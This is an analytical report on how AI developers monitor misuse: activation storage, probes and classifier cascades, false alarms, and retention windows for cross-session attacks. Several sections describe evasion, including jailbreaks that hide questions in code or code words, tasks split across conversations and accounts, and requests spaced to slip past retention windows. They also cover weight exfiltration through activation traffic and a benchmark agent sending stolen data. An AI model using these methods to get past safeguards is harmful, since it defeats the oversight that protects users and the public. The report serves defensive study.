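Storing sparse features saves more space than lowering precision. In a sample of Gemma Scope autoencoders that the same paper tested, roughly 40 to 120 features were active per token. A developer would record each active feature's number in the dictionary and its strength, which together take about four bytes for a dictionary of 16,000 features. Each token would therefore take about 160 to 480 bytes. If 100 features at five bytes each were enough for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 30 days of records at a trillion tokens a day would take 15 petabytes and cost about $300,000 a month to store, compared with $20 million for the full layer.

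This approach loses information because the autoencoder only approximates the original activations. Lieberum and colleagues show that the approximation gets worse as the number of active features falls, and they say that researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to measure an autoencoder's quality. If the autoencoder has no feature for a new kind of misuse, the record may omit what an investigator needs. Sparse features are therefore better suited to finding known patterns than to answering questions the developer did not anticipate when training the autoencoder.

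Fingerprints are smaller still, but *TOPLOC* (2025) uses them for a different purpose, which is to check that a company running a model for someone else used the model it promised. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values from the model's final activations and encodes them as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. At two bytes per coefficient, the fingerprint takes 256 bytes per 32 tokens, or eight bytes per token. For a model with a width of 4,096, the full final activations would take 8,192 bytes per token, or 1,024 times as much.

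A developer that keeps text instead of activations could later recompute the activations and use a TOPLOC fingerprint to confirm that they match the ones the model originally produced. The fingerprint contains too little of the original activations for a safety team to run a probe on it. Text and fingerprint together would take about 12 bytes per token, so keeping 30 days of both at a trillion tokens a day would cost about $7,200 a month.

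### Keeping the text and recomputing

A developer that has the stored transcript and the model can regenerate the activations by running the transcript back through the model and recording what each layer computes. This is faster than generating the original conversation, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel instead of writing its answer one token at a time.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 810 billion operations per token. Long transcripts take more computation per token because the model also compares each token with all the earlier ones. At about 100,000 tokens, those comparisons roughly double the work for each new token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters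 count.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for about $3 an hour. At those rates, recomputing the bank employee's 10,000-token exchange would take about 20 seconds of one chip's time and cost less than two cents. The model is too large for one chip, so several would share the work. The table compares recomputing a million tokens with storing their activations for 30 days.

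| Option for a million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Store the text for 30 days | $0.00008 |
| Store one layer for 30 days | $0.66 |
| Store all layers for 30 days | $83 |
| Recompute all layers once | $1.70 |

At these prices, recomputing every transcript once would cost about a fiftieth as much as storing all the layers. Storing one layer is cheaper than recomputing only if the developer expects to re-examine more than about 40% of its traffic, and an investigation normally involves a tiny fraction of that. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would spend about $50,000 on computing to re-examine 0.1% of a month's traffic, compared with $20 million to store one layer for all of it.

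Lieberum and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their own project. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and expected this to hold in general. At the retail prices used here, regenerating is cheaper even for Gemma 2 9B. Storing one location for a million tokens costs about 27 cents for 30 days, while regenerating it costs about 4 cents. The results probably differ because Google's own hard drives cost it far less than retail cloud storage, and because its researchers got fewer than 400 trillion operations a second from their chips.

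The larger difference is in how people use the data. The Gemma Scope team read the same activations repeatedly to train autoencoders with different settings, so without stored copies it would have had to regenerate them many times. A safety team will never look at most of its records again. Even if storage were as cheap as Lieberum and colleagues found, recomputing would cost less for a team that re-examined one transcript in a thousand.

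To recompute activations, the developer needs the complete input, including system instructions, documents, images, tool results and any hidden reasoning, because a missing passage changes the activations of everything after it. The developer does not need to reproduce the model's random sampling, because the transcript already records the words it produced.

The developer also needs the exact version of the weights that produced the answer. Storing old versions costs little. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which would cost about $16 a month to store. The developer would also have to store any customised versions it runs for customers, and record which version handled each request. Finally, it would need the original settings, such as numerical precision and any adjustments the server made to the model's activations.

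Even then, the recomputed activations may not match the originals exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different totals. The order can change with the type of chip, the software version and the number of other requests the server is processing. To reproduce activations bit for bit, the developer would have to keep all of these the same, which would probably slow its service.

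Most probes should tolerate differences in the last few digits. Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because a tiny change can send a token to a different part of the network, which produces a larger change later. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint designed to tolerate small variations between runs on graphics processors, so a developer could use it to distinguish ordinary rounding differences from a wrong model version.

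None of this helps if the developer has deleted the text, as it normally must under zero data retention. Even if it kept a probe's score, it could not later run a better probe on the same text.

### Limits on outbound traffic

Developers also have a security reason to keep activations where the model runs. To steal a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a thief would have to copy out 810 gigabytes of weights. A developer can slow this down by capping the rate at which data leaves the secure part of its network. The cap would also restrict how quickly activations could be sent out. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4.

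The cap works because text takes up little data. A server that processes 5,000 tokens a second handles only about 20 kilobytes of text a second. If the developer set the cap at ten times that rate, a thief would need 47 days to copy the weights from that server, and security staff might notice the theft during that time.

If the server also had to export one layer of activations, the developer would have to raise the cap to at least 164 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could copy the weights in 82 minutes, or in 39 seconds if the cap were high enough to export all layers. The theft might also be hard for monitoring software to detect, because activations and weights are both long lists of two-byte numbers.

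Capping each server's traffic is not enough for a large service. A thief who controlled all 2,300 servers needed for a trillion tokens a day could send a different piece of the weights from each one. Even if each server sent data only at the rate needed for text, the theft would take only about five hours. A developer also needs to cap total traffic where it can and control where the data goes. Exporting activations would weaken both measures, because it would create a large volume of legitimate traffic in which a thief could hide the weights.

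Activations are also sensitive. Someone who has them may be able to reconstruct the customer's text, so deleting transcripts but keeping activations would not remove the private information. A competitor could also use large numbers of activations to train a copy of the model.

The practical solution is to run probes inside the secure area and send out only the scores. At one four-byte score per token, the scores take no more bandwidth than the text. An outside researcher who needs the activations themselves would have to work on the developer's machines. Because of the same limits, developers are unlikely to include activations in monitoring records that customers hold in their own cloud accounts, even if the customers are willing to store them.

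## How much can be checked while the model is answering?

A developer can probably check every request for dangerous content while the model is answering and use only about 1% more compute. It does this by checking all traffic with a method that uses very little compute, and the few cases that look suspicious with one that uses much more. Delay, false alarms and skilled attackers limit live monitoring more than the extra compute does.

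### Delay

Suppose Claude takes half a second to start answering the bank employee's question and then writes 50 tokens a second. A 500-token answer takes about ten seconds, but the employee can start reading after half a second because the server streams the answer, sending each piece as the model writes it.

A check on the prompt can lengthen that first half-second. If the server finishes the check before starting the model, the employee waits for both. If it runs them at the same time, the employee notices a delay only when the check takes longer than the model.

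Checking an answer while the model writes it can slow down every token. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes one every 20 milliseconds. If the server stopped for a 5-millisecond check after each token, the speed would fall to 40 tokens a second, and a 500-token answer would take 2.5 seconds longer. A check that runs in parallel adds no delay as long as it keeps up with the model.

The developer must also decide what to do with text it has not finished checking. It can hold back the whole answer, which is safest but leaves the employee with an empty screen for ten seconds. It can stream the answer and cut it off if the check finds a problem, although the employee keeps whatever has already appeared. Or it can deliver the answer and flag it for later review, which adds no delay but lets a harmful answer through.

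*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system that streamed answers to users while a classifier scored the answer again after every token, so that the server could stop as soon as the score passed a threshold. During testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this error, one tester seemed at first to have defeated the whole system.

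OpenAI can pause an answer to check it for harmful content. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), probes monitor the activations of two models, Sol and Terra, for signs that harmful content is coming. If they find any, the server stops sending text while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or resume it. Most users should never notice this. OpenAI's description does not give the length of the pause.

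Timing matters more for agents, because stopping an agent after it has deleted a file does not restore the file. A check on a tool call therefore has to finish before the tool runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that when the company's monitor flags GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, as possibly exceeding its instructions, users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be asked to review the action. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen to legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security, so a bank that runs an agent overnight might find in the morning that it had halted.

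### The cost of a cascade

A cascade is a series of checks in which each one passes only its suspicious cases to the next. Suppose a developer's cheap check costs 0.1% of the computation the model itself uses. It scores every request and clears 95% of them. The other 5% go to an expensive check, which costs 20% of the model's computation and decides whether to block. The average extra cost per request is:

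0.1% + (5% × 20%) = 1.1%

Running the second, more compute-intensive check on every request would use 20% of the model's computation. The amount saved by screening requests with the first check depends on how much computation that check uses and the share of traffic it escalates. If it escalated 10% of requests, the total would rise to 2.1%. If it used 5% of the model's computation instead of 0.1%, the total would be 6%.

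The first check, which uses little compute, can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers the second, more compute-intensive check. Its misses are more serious because those requests never reach the second check. If each check catches 95% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, the two in sequence catch about 90%. Developers therefore set the first check's threshold low.

In Anthropic's early system, which had no cascade, Sharma and colleagues ran one classifier on every prompt and another on every answer. Together, the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both were language models that Anthropic had trained on examples another model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For instance, the constitution permitted explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

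In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three successors at Anthropic. The table compares them with an older system that had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. A "serious weakness" is an attack method that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost relative to the older classifiers | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
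|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, larger model for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger model for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The small model in the third row cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. It still accounted for 77% of the system's cost because it processed all the traffic. Anthropic cut this cost by replacing the small model with a probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. For escalated traffic, the system combined the scores from the probe and Haiku, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

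The 3.5% figure is a share of the computation the older classifiers used, not of the model's own. If those classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues' did, the new system would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers tested different classifiers on different models.

Google DeepMind built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe classified the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and only the uncertain ones went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. One version made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

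The first check in OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5.6 detects only whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules judges whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. A topic is probably harder to disguise than an intention, but filtering by topic also sends harmless conversations, such as biology homework, to the second check, which uses more compute.

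Some live checks still take a lot of compute. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, looking for actions the user did not authorise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

### Why probes are cheap

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

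probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are their weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, probes on every layer would take about 4.1 million operations per token. The model itself takes about 810 billion, so the probes would add about 0.0005% to the computation, far less than the 0.1% in the example above.

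A separate classifier has to process the text from the beginning. Even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 2,000 times as many as this probe. The difference grows when a developer looks for several kinds of misuse at once, as Anthropic does. Ten separate classifiers would each have to process the text, while ten probes could share one set of activations.

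The score for a single token is unreliable, because a harmless word can produce a brief spike. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens. In use, the server updates a running average with each new token, so it has to store only one number between tokens.

Training a probe to work during an answer is also difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with ordinary chemistry. If training penalised the probe equally at every token, the probe would learn to flag the ordinary part too. Anthropic gave most of the weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the probe could give the opening a low score and raise the score later.

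On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, this probe did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. It worked best when it used every layer of the model, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either one alone.

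### False alarms

A low rate of false alarms can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which ten are real attacks. If it refuses 0.05% of requests, it refuses 500. Even if it catches all ten attacks, 490 of the 500 refusals are mistakes.

Anthropic's prototype was unusable for this reason. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with that figure, which makes the progress look larger than it probably was. In their own tests, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused only 0.036%. Adding the probe meant the system needed much less compute but refused slightly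 more often.

The 0.05% figure comes from running the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is better evidence than a test on selected questions, but an average over all users hides large differences between them. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the security questions. So at the bank, the security team would face far more interruptions than the loan officers.

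OpenAI accepted more false alarms when it released GPT-5.6. It says the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and it lets users in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Wrongly blocked users can therefore still get an answer, which makes this a sensible compromise if the less capable model cannot do much harm.

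### Determined attackers

Developers test live checks by paying people to defeat them. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field, because someone planning a weapon would need help with many steps.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of their prototype. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But this prototype refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic tested the more usable version with automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them.

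Attackers later found they could get around this design because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the answer. They could scatter a forbidden question through computer code, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. Reading the prompt and answer together made these tricks harder. The tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% with one trick and 32% with another.

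Testers attacked the system with the probe for about 1,736 hours. In 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the new system is stronger than the older one. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

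OpenAI's results are less reassuring, especially for hacking. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of dangerous cyber cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked for long agent tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without reducing the model's skill.

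Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see each classifier's verdict immediately. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. A developer should therefore assume that some skilled attackers will get past its live checks and that it will need another way to find them.

### Unfamiliar inputs

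Live checks also fail when real requests differ from the examples used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table shows how often several designs made mistakes. In the "disguised" attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story.

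| Check | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Standard attention probe | 0.0% | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 82% | 10% | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| Preferred probe | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
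| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% |

In a 900,000-token prompt, averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage almost to nothing. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, has much the same problem. Using only the highest scores finds the passage, but then any single token can cause a false alarm.

The preferred probe averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This makes one odd token unlikely to cause an alarm, while a short harmful passage still stands out. Another option for Google DeepMind was to train an attention probe on long prompts, which reduced its misses to 1.3% but made training cost 22 times as much.

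Neither remedy solves the other problems. The preferred probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several conversation turns and 42% of disguised attacks. Google DeepMind's probes also checked only the prompt, so they would miss an attack that became visible only in the answer.

These miss rates partly reflect a commercial choice. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. A developer more worried about attacks could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but it would also interrupt more customers. Even so, Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

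### What remains after the check

Once the hardware has overwritten the activations and the developer has deleted the transcript, only the probe's score remains, and the developer cannot run a better probe later. Suppose such a developer used the standard attention probe in March and switched to the preferred probe in April. If real attacks resembled the test, the standard probe would have missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts in March.

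This is likely to happen often, because probes are improving quickly. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to generate about 2,500 probe designs in a single run. The best design closed about half the gap in test errors between the standard attention probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible.

If a developer stores each score instead of only whether it passed the threshold, investigators who later decide the threshold was too high can list the requests that fell just below it. They also need to know which model and probe produced each score. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, so a score of 0.8 on Sol may not mean the same as 0.8 on Terra.

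### One request at a time

A live check can examine only the data it is given, which may include the whole of the current conversation but not earlier conversations or those on other accounts. If an attacker tries 500 variations of a forbidden request and the check stops 99% of them, about five still get through. If the system keeps no record of the 495 blocked attempts, it cannot use them as evidence against the attacker.

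Developers can design live checks to use information from earlier requests. OpenAI may examine an account more closely once the account passes a set level of risk, and its monitors for Astra take in more context for users it considers high-risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI tested it on difficult cases involving self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. Any such system has to store some information between requests, even if only a score or a short summary.

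It also has to know which requests come from the same person. Many people may use one business's API account, so OpenAI lets businesses attach a user identifier to each request. If the bank does not do this, OpenAI may be unable to tell one employee's repeated attempts from everyone else's ordinary requests.

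## Which kinds of misuse can be found only by keeping records?

A developer needs stored records to find misuse when the signs are spread over several requests, or when it learns what to look for only after answering the requests. With 30 days of records, it can probably catch many such cases. An attacker can still avoid detection by working slowly enough, and one who uses many accounts may escape however long the developer keeps its records.

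### Patterns across requests

An attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to The Next Web. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. A member of the company's security team could have good reasons to ask any of these questions, but together they may suggest that someone is planning a break-in.

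Splitting a task can get past a model's safeguards. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when asked directly. A weaker model got 51% right by asking GPT-5 about harmless-looking parts of each question and combining the answers. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the weaker model's correct answers were probably guesses.

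Splitting a harmful task into parts is more effective when each part goes to a separate conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary device. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained the whole task, 26% when the attacker spread it over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new conversation. The effect varied between models, and splitting made little difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

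Repeated rewording of a blocked request is easier to detect, because the developer can count each account's blocked requests and delete the text. But the developer can't tell from the count alone whether a user is an attacker or a biology teacher whose lessons keep setting off the classifier, so it may still want to keep the text.

Stolen credentials may show up only as a change in how an account is used. If a bank normally uses its account to process loan documents during office hours, a night of questions about network intrusion from a new IP address is suspicious, but only a developer that knows the bank's usual pattern would notice. Much of this evidence is metadata, so the developer may not need the text of the conversations to detect the change.

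Attackers may also coordinate across accounts, as OpenAI warns, so that each account sends only a few requests. The developer then has to compare records from different accounts and work out which belong together.

Any of these attacks can take an afternoon or several months. An AI agent can work through a split task in hours, so a developer that kept records for only a day could still examine the whole task. Longer retention helps mainly when a campaign is slow or evidence arrives late.

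### What a window holds

Suppose an attacker sends suspicious requests at random times, one every five days on average, and a reviewer must see five of them together to recognise the campaign. The number in a window then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random, independent events. If a window holds *m* suspicious requests on average, the chance that it holds at least five is:

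1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

A 30-day window holds six on average, which gives:

1 − e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 18 + 36 + 54) = 1 − 0.00248 × 115 ≈ 71%

The table gives results for three windows, assuming the campaign has run for at least 90 days. In the last column, the review takes place 20 days after the attacker stops.

| Window | Average number held during the campaign | Chance of at least five during the campaign | Chance of at least five 20 days after it ends |
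|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.4 | 1.4% | 0% |
| 30 days | 6 | 71% | 5% |
| 90 days | 18 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The last column shows why a developer needs a longer window to act on late information. If a tip arrives *D* days after a request, the developer can find that request only if it keeps records for longer than *D* days. When a victim reports a campaign 20 days after it ends, a developer with a 30-day window has records of only the last ten days, which contain two suspicious requests on average. If the report comes 30 days or more after the campaign ends, the developer has no records of it.

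New detectors have the same limitation, since a developer can run them only on transcripts it still has. Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged content helps little, because a new classifier is most useful for finding requests that the earlier one missed and therefore did not flag.

The middle column assumes a single review, so it understates how well short windows work when software reviews accounts repeatedly. Checking a 7-day window at the end of each week for 12 weeks raises the chance of finding five requests in the same window at least once from 1.4% to 16%. Continuous checking raises it to a little over a third, because it also finds groups that begin in one week and end in the next. With a 30-day window, three consecutive monthly reviews give a 98% chance.

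Attackers can lower these figures by spacing out their requests. An attacker who sends one suspicious request every eight days will never have five in the same 30-day window. But suppose the attacker needs 40 suspicious requests and sends them in batches of four, waiting for each batch to leave the window before sending the next. The campaign takes at least 63 days against a 7-day window, 270 days against a 30-day window and 810 days against a 90-day window. So a longer window slows down even an attacker who knows exactly how the monitor works.

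Attackers can read the standard retention periods in the developers' documentation. Anthropic says its software for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will analyse a "rolling window" of traffic but, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, does not say how long that window is. Without knowing its length, attackers will find it harder to plan around the system, and customers will find it harder to judge how much it protects them.

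The model's inputs are guesses. Real attackers do not send requests at a steady average rate, and a reviewer might need two requests to recognise one campaign and 20 to recognise another. The experiments described below do not resolve this uncertainty, because they measure history in messages or conversations instead of days, and none compares a 30-day window with a shorter or longer one.

### Monitors that remember

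In most tests, monitors catch more misuse when they can use earlier requests. Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts, then measured how reliably a monitor ranked harmful cases above harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.71 when it evaluated prompts one at a time and 0.86 when it was given up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history. A smaller classifier trained on the same kind of attack improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

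A monitor that looked only at a user's latest prompts, always fewer than 100, worked well when half of them were harmful. Attackers could defeat it by sending many ordinary questions, so that the harmful prompts were no longer among the latest. Keeping the most suspicious prompts made this evasion harder, but large numbers of ordinary questions still caused many more false alarms.

Isak and Dressman found a larger benefit in a test with 336 scenarios. A model that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of attacks. When the same model was given the 20 most suspicious messages from across all of a user's conversations, it caught 72.0%. About 95% of its flags were correct in both cases, but that share would be far lower on real traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

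More history does not always help a monitor. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 different amounts of history from 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios were ordinary work, and half were legitimate work that resembled an attack.

| What the monitor saw | Attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
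|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message, in order | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full history was well within the amount of text Claude can process at once, so Claude had the evidence for the attacks it missed. It probably did worse because the relevant messages were among so many others. The test is small, and Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, a security company. He had another model rewrite many of the attacks until they got past the monitor that saw one conversation at a time, which partly explains that monitor's poor result.

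A developer that keeps 30 days of text therefore also needs a good way to choose what its monitor examines. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites a similar finding by Hills and colleagues about an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

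Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor versions on about 6,200 transcripts. One, a sequential monitor, re-examines the whole conversation after each new message. Monitors that judged the agent's actions recognised split tasks within a single conversation well, scoring 0.95 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, but were much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment.

Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the attacker's goal was achieved. In split tasks, this period typically lasted ten messages. In one transcript, the agent drafted a deceptive email at message 14 and sent stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would have been too late to prevent the theft, but a developer that still had the transcript could have used the alarm to close the account and warn the victim.

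A language model wrote the agents' side of these conversations and simulated their tools' outputs, so the scores may not carry over to real attacks. Pramod and colleagues also measured how many attacks a monitor caught while allowing it to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A large service could not tolerate that many false alarms if each one interrupted a customer.

### Linking accounts

A monitor that keeps a history for each user will miss an attack if the attacker uses a different account for each part. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to catch such attacks. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with requests of similar meaning from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model examines its requests together.

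The researchers mixed simulated attacks with harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that examined each conversation separately. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while refusing something in about 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. The monitor that examined conversations separately caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate.

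With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of campaigns and the ordinary one caught 55%, and each falsely flagged 1.5% of harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks. Brown and colleagues say the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but does not disappear.

The new monitor added little delay for about 99% of requests, because the language model rarely had to examine a group. Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat it and found that changing file names or vocabulary could make related requests look unrelated. The researchers changed the grouping method in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because attackers tended to reuse variants of the same text even when they switched accounts.

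Determined attackers can leave much weaker links between their accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies against tasks split across accounts. When the service could not link the attacker's accounts, no policy reliably stopped these tasks while keeping false blocks within strict limits.

Keeping text for longer does little to solve this problem. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by details that are harder for an attacker to multiply than user names, such as payment details, device fingerprints and network addresses. These are all metadata, so a developer could keep them after deleting the text of what users asked. The developer could also make new accounts harder to create, for example by requiring proof of identity, although this would burden honest customers too.

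A developer can also link unrelated requests by mistake. If the bank attaches no user identifiers to its requests, harmless questions from several employees may look like one person's task split into parts. Monitoring over a longer period can combine more unrelated questions.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

The false alarms that trouble live checks are also a problem for monitors that judge whole accounts. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. Among a million accounts, it will raise:

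1,000,000 × 0.1% = about 1,000 false alarms

It will find at most one attacker. If a person spends 20 minutes on each flag, finding that attacker takes more than 330 hours of work.

Large developers already act on many more accounts than this. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). These bans cover all policy violations, most of which were probably much easier to recognise than a slow campaign, so they are little guide to how common such campaigns are. A developer would also want to be more careful before cutting off a bank or hospital over a few ambiguous questions.

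A longer window can make false alarms much more common. Suppose an innocent user sends a request that looks suspicious once every 100 days on average, again at random. The table gives the Poisson results for this user and for the attacker who sends a suspicious request every five days.

| Window | Suspicious requests needed for a flag | Chance of flagging the attacker | Innocent accounts flagged per million |
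|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 5 | 71% | 16 |
| 90 days | 5 | Over 99.9% | 2,300 |
| 90 days | 9 | 99.3% | 0.5 |

If the developer extends the window from 30 days to 90 and changes nothing else, it flags nearly 150 times as many innocent accounts. If it also raises the threshold from five requests to nine, it catches more attackers and flags fewer innocent accounts than with the 30-day window. This is the best statistical argument for keeping records longer, because an attacker's steady activity becomes easier to distinguish over time from an innocent user's occasional odd request.

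The argument is weaker for people whose jobs involve suspicious-looking requests. Someone on the bank's security team might send several a day, and would exceed any threshold low enough to catch a slow attacker. To tell the two apart, the developer has to look at what they asked and perhaps contact the bank, because waiting longer does not help. A higher threshold also misses any campaign that needs only five requests.

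A second check can remove most false alarms. If it clears 99% of the 1,000 innocent accounts, ten remain for each attacker, which a small team could investigate. But the person or language model doing this check will usually need more than the score that caused the first alarm.

### Replacing text with a summary

A developer could try deleting the text of conversations and keeping only a short record of what each user has obtained. Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, works this way. Experts first list the components an attacker would need for a kind of attack, such as a fake login page and an email template. A language model checks the answers in each conversation and marks any component the user has obtained. Magnet combines these marks across conversations and flags the user once they have obtained enough of the components on a list.

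A checklist of 1,000 components needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, per user, and the developer could delete each conversation once the language model had examined it. In the 336 scenarios, Magnet detected 75.0% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for the monitor that was given 20 selected messages. The difference is small, but it suggests that a checklist can preserve much of the useful information.

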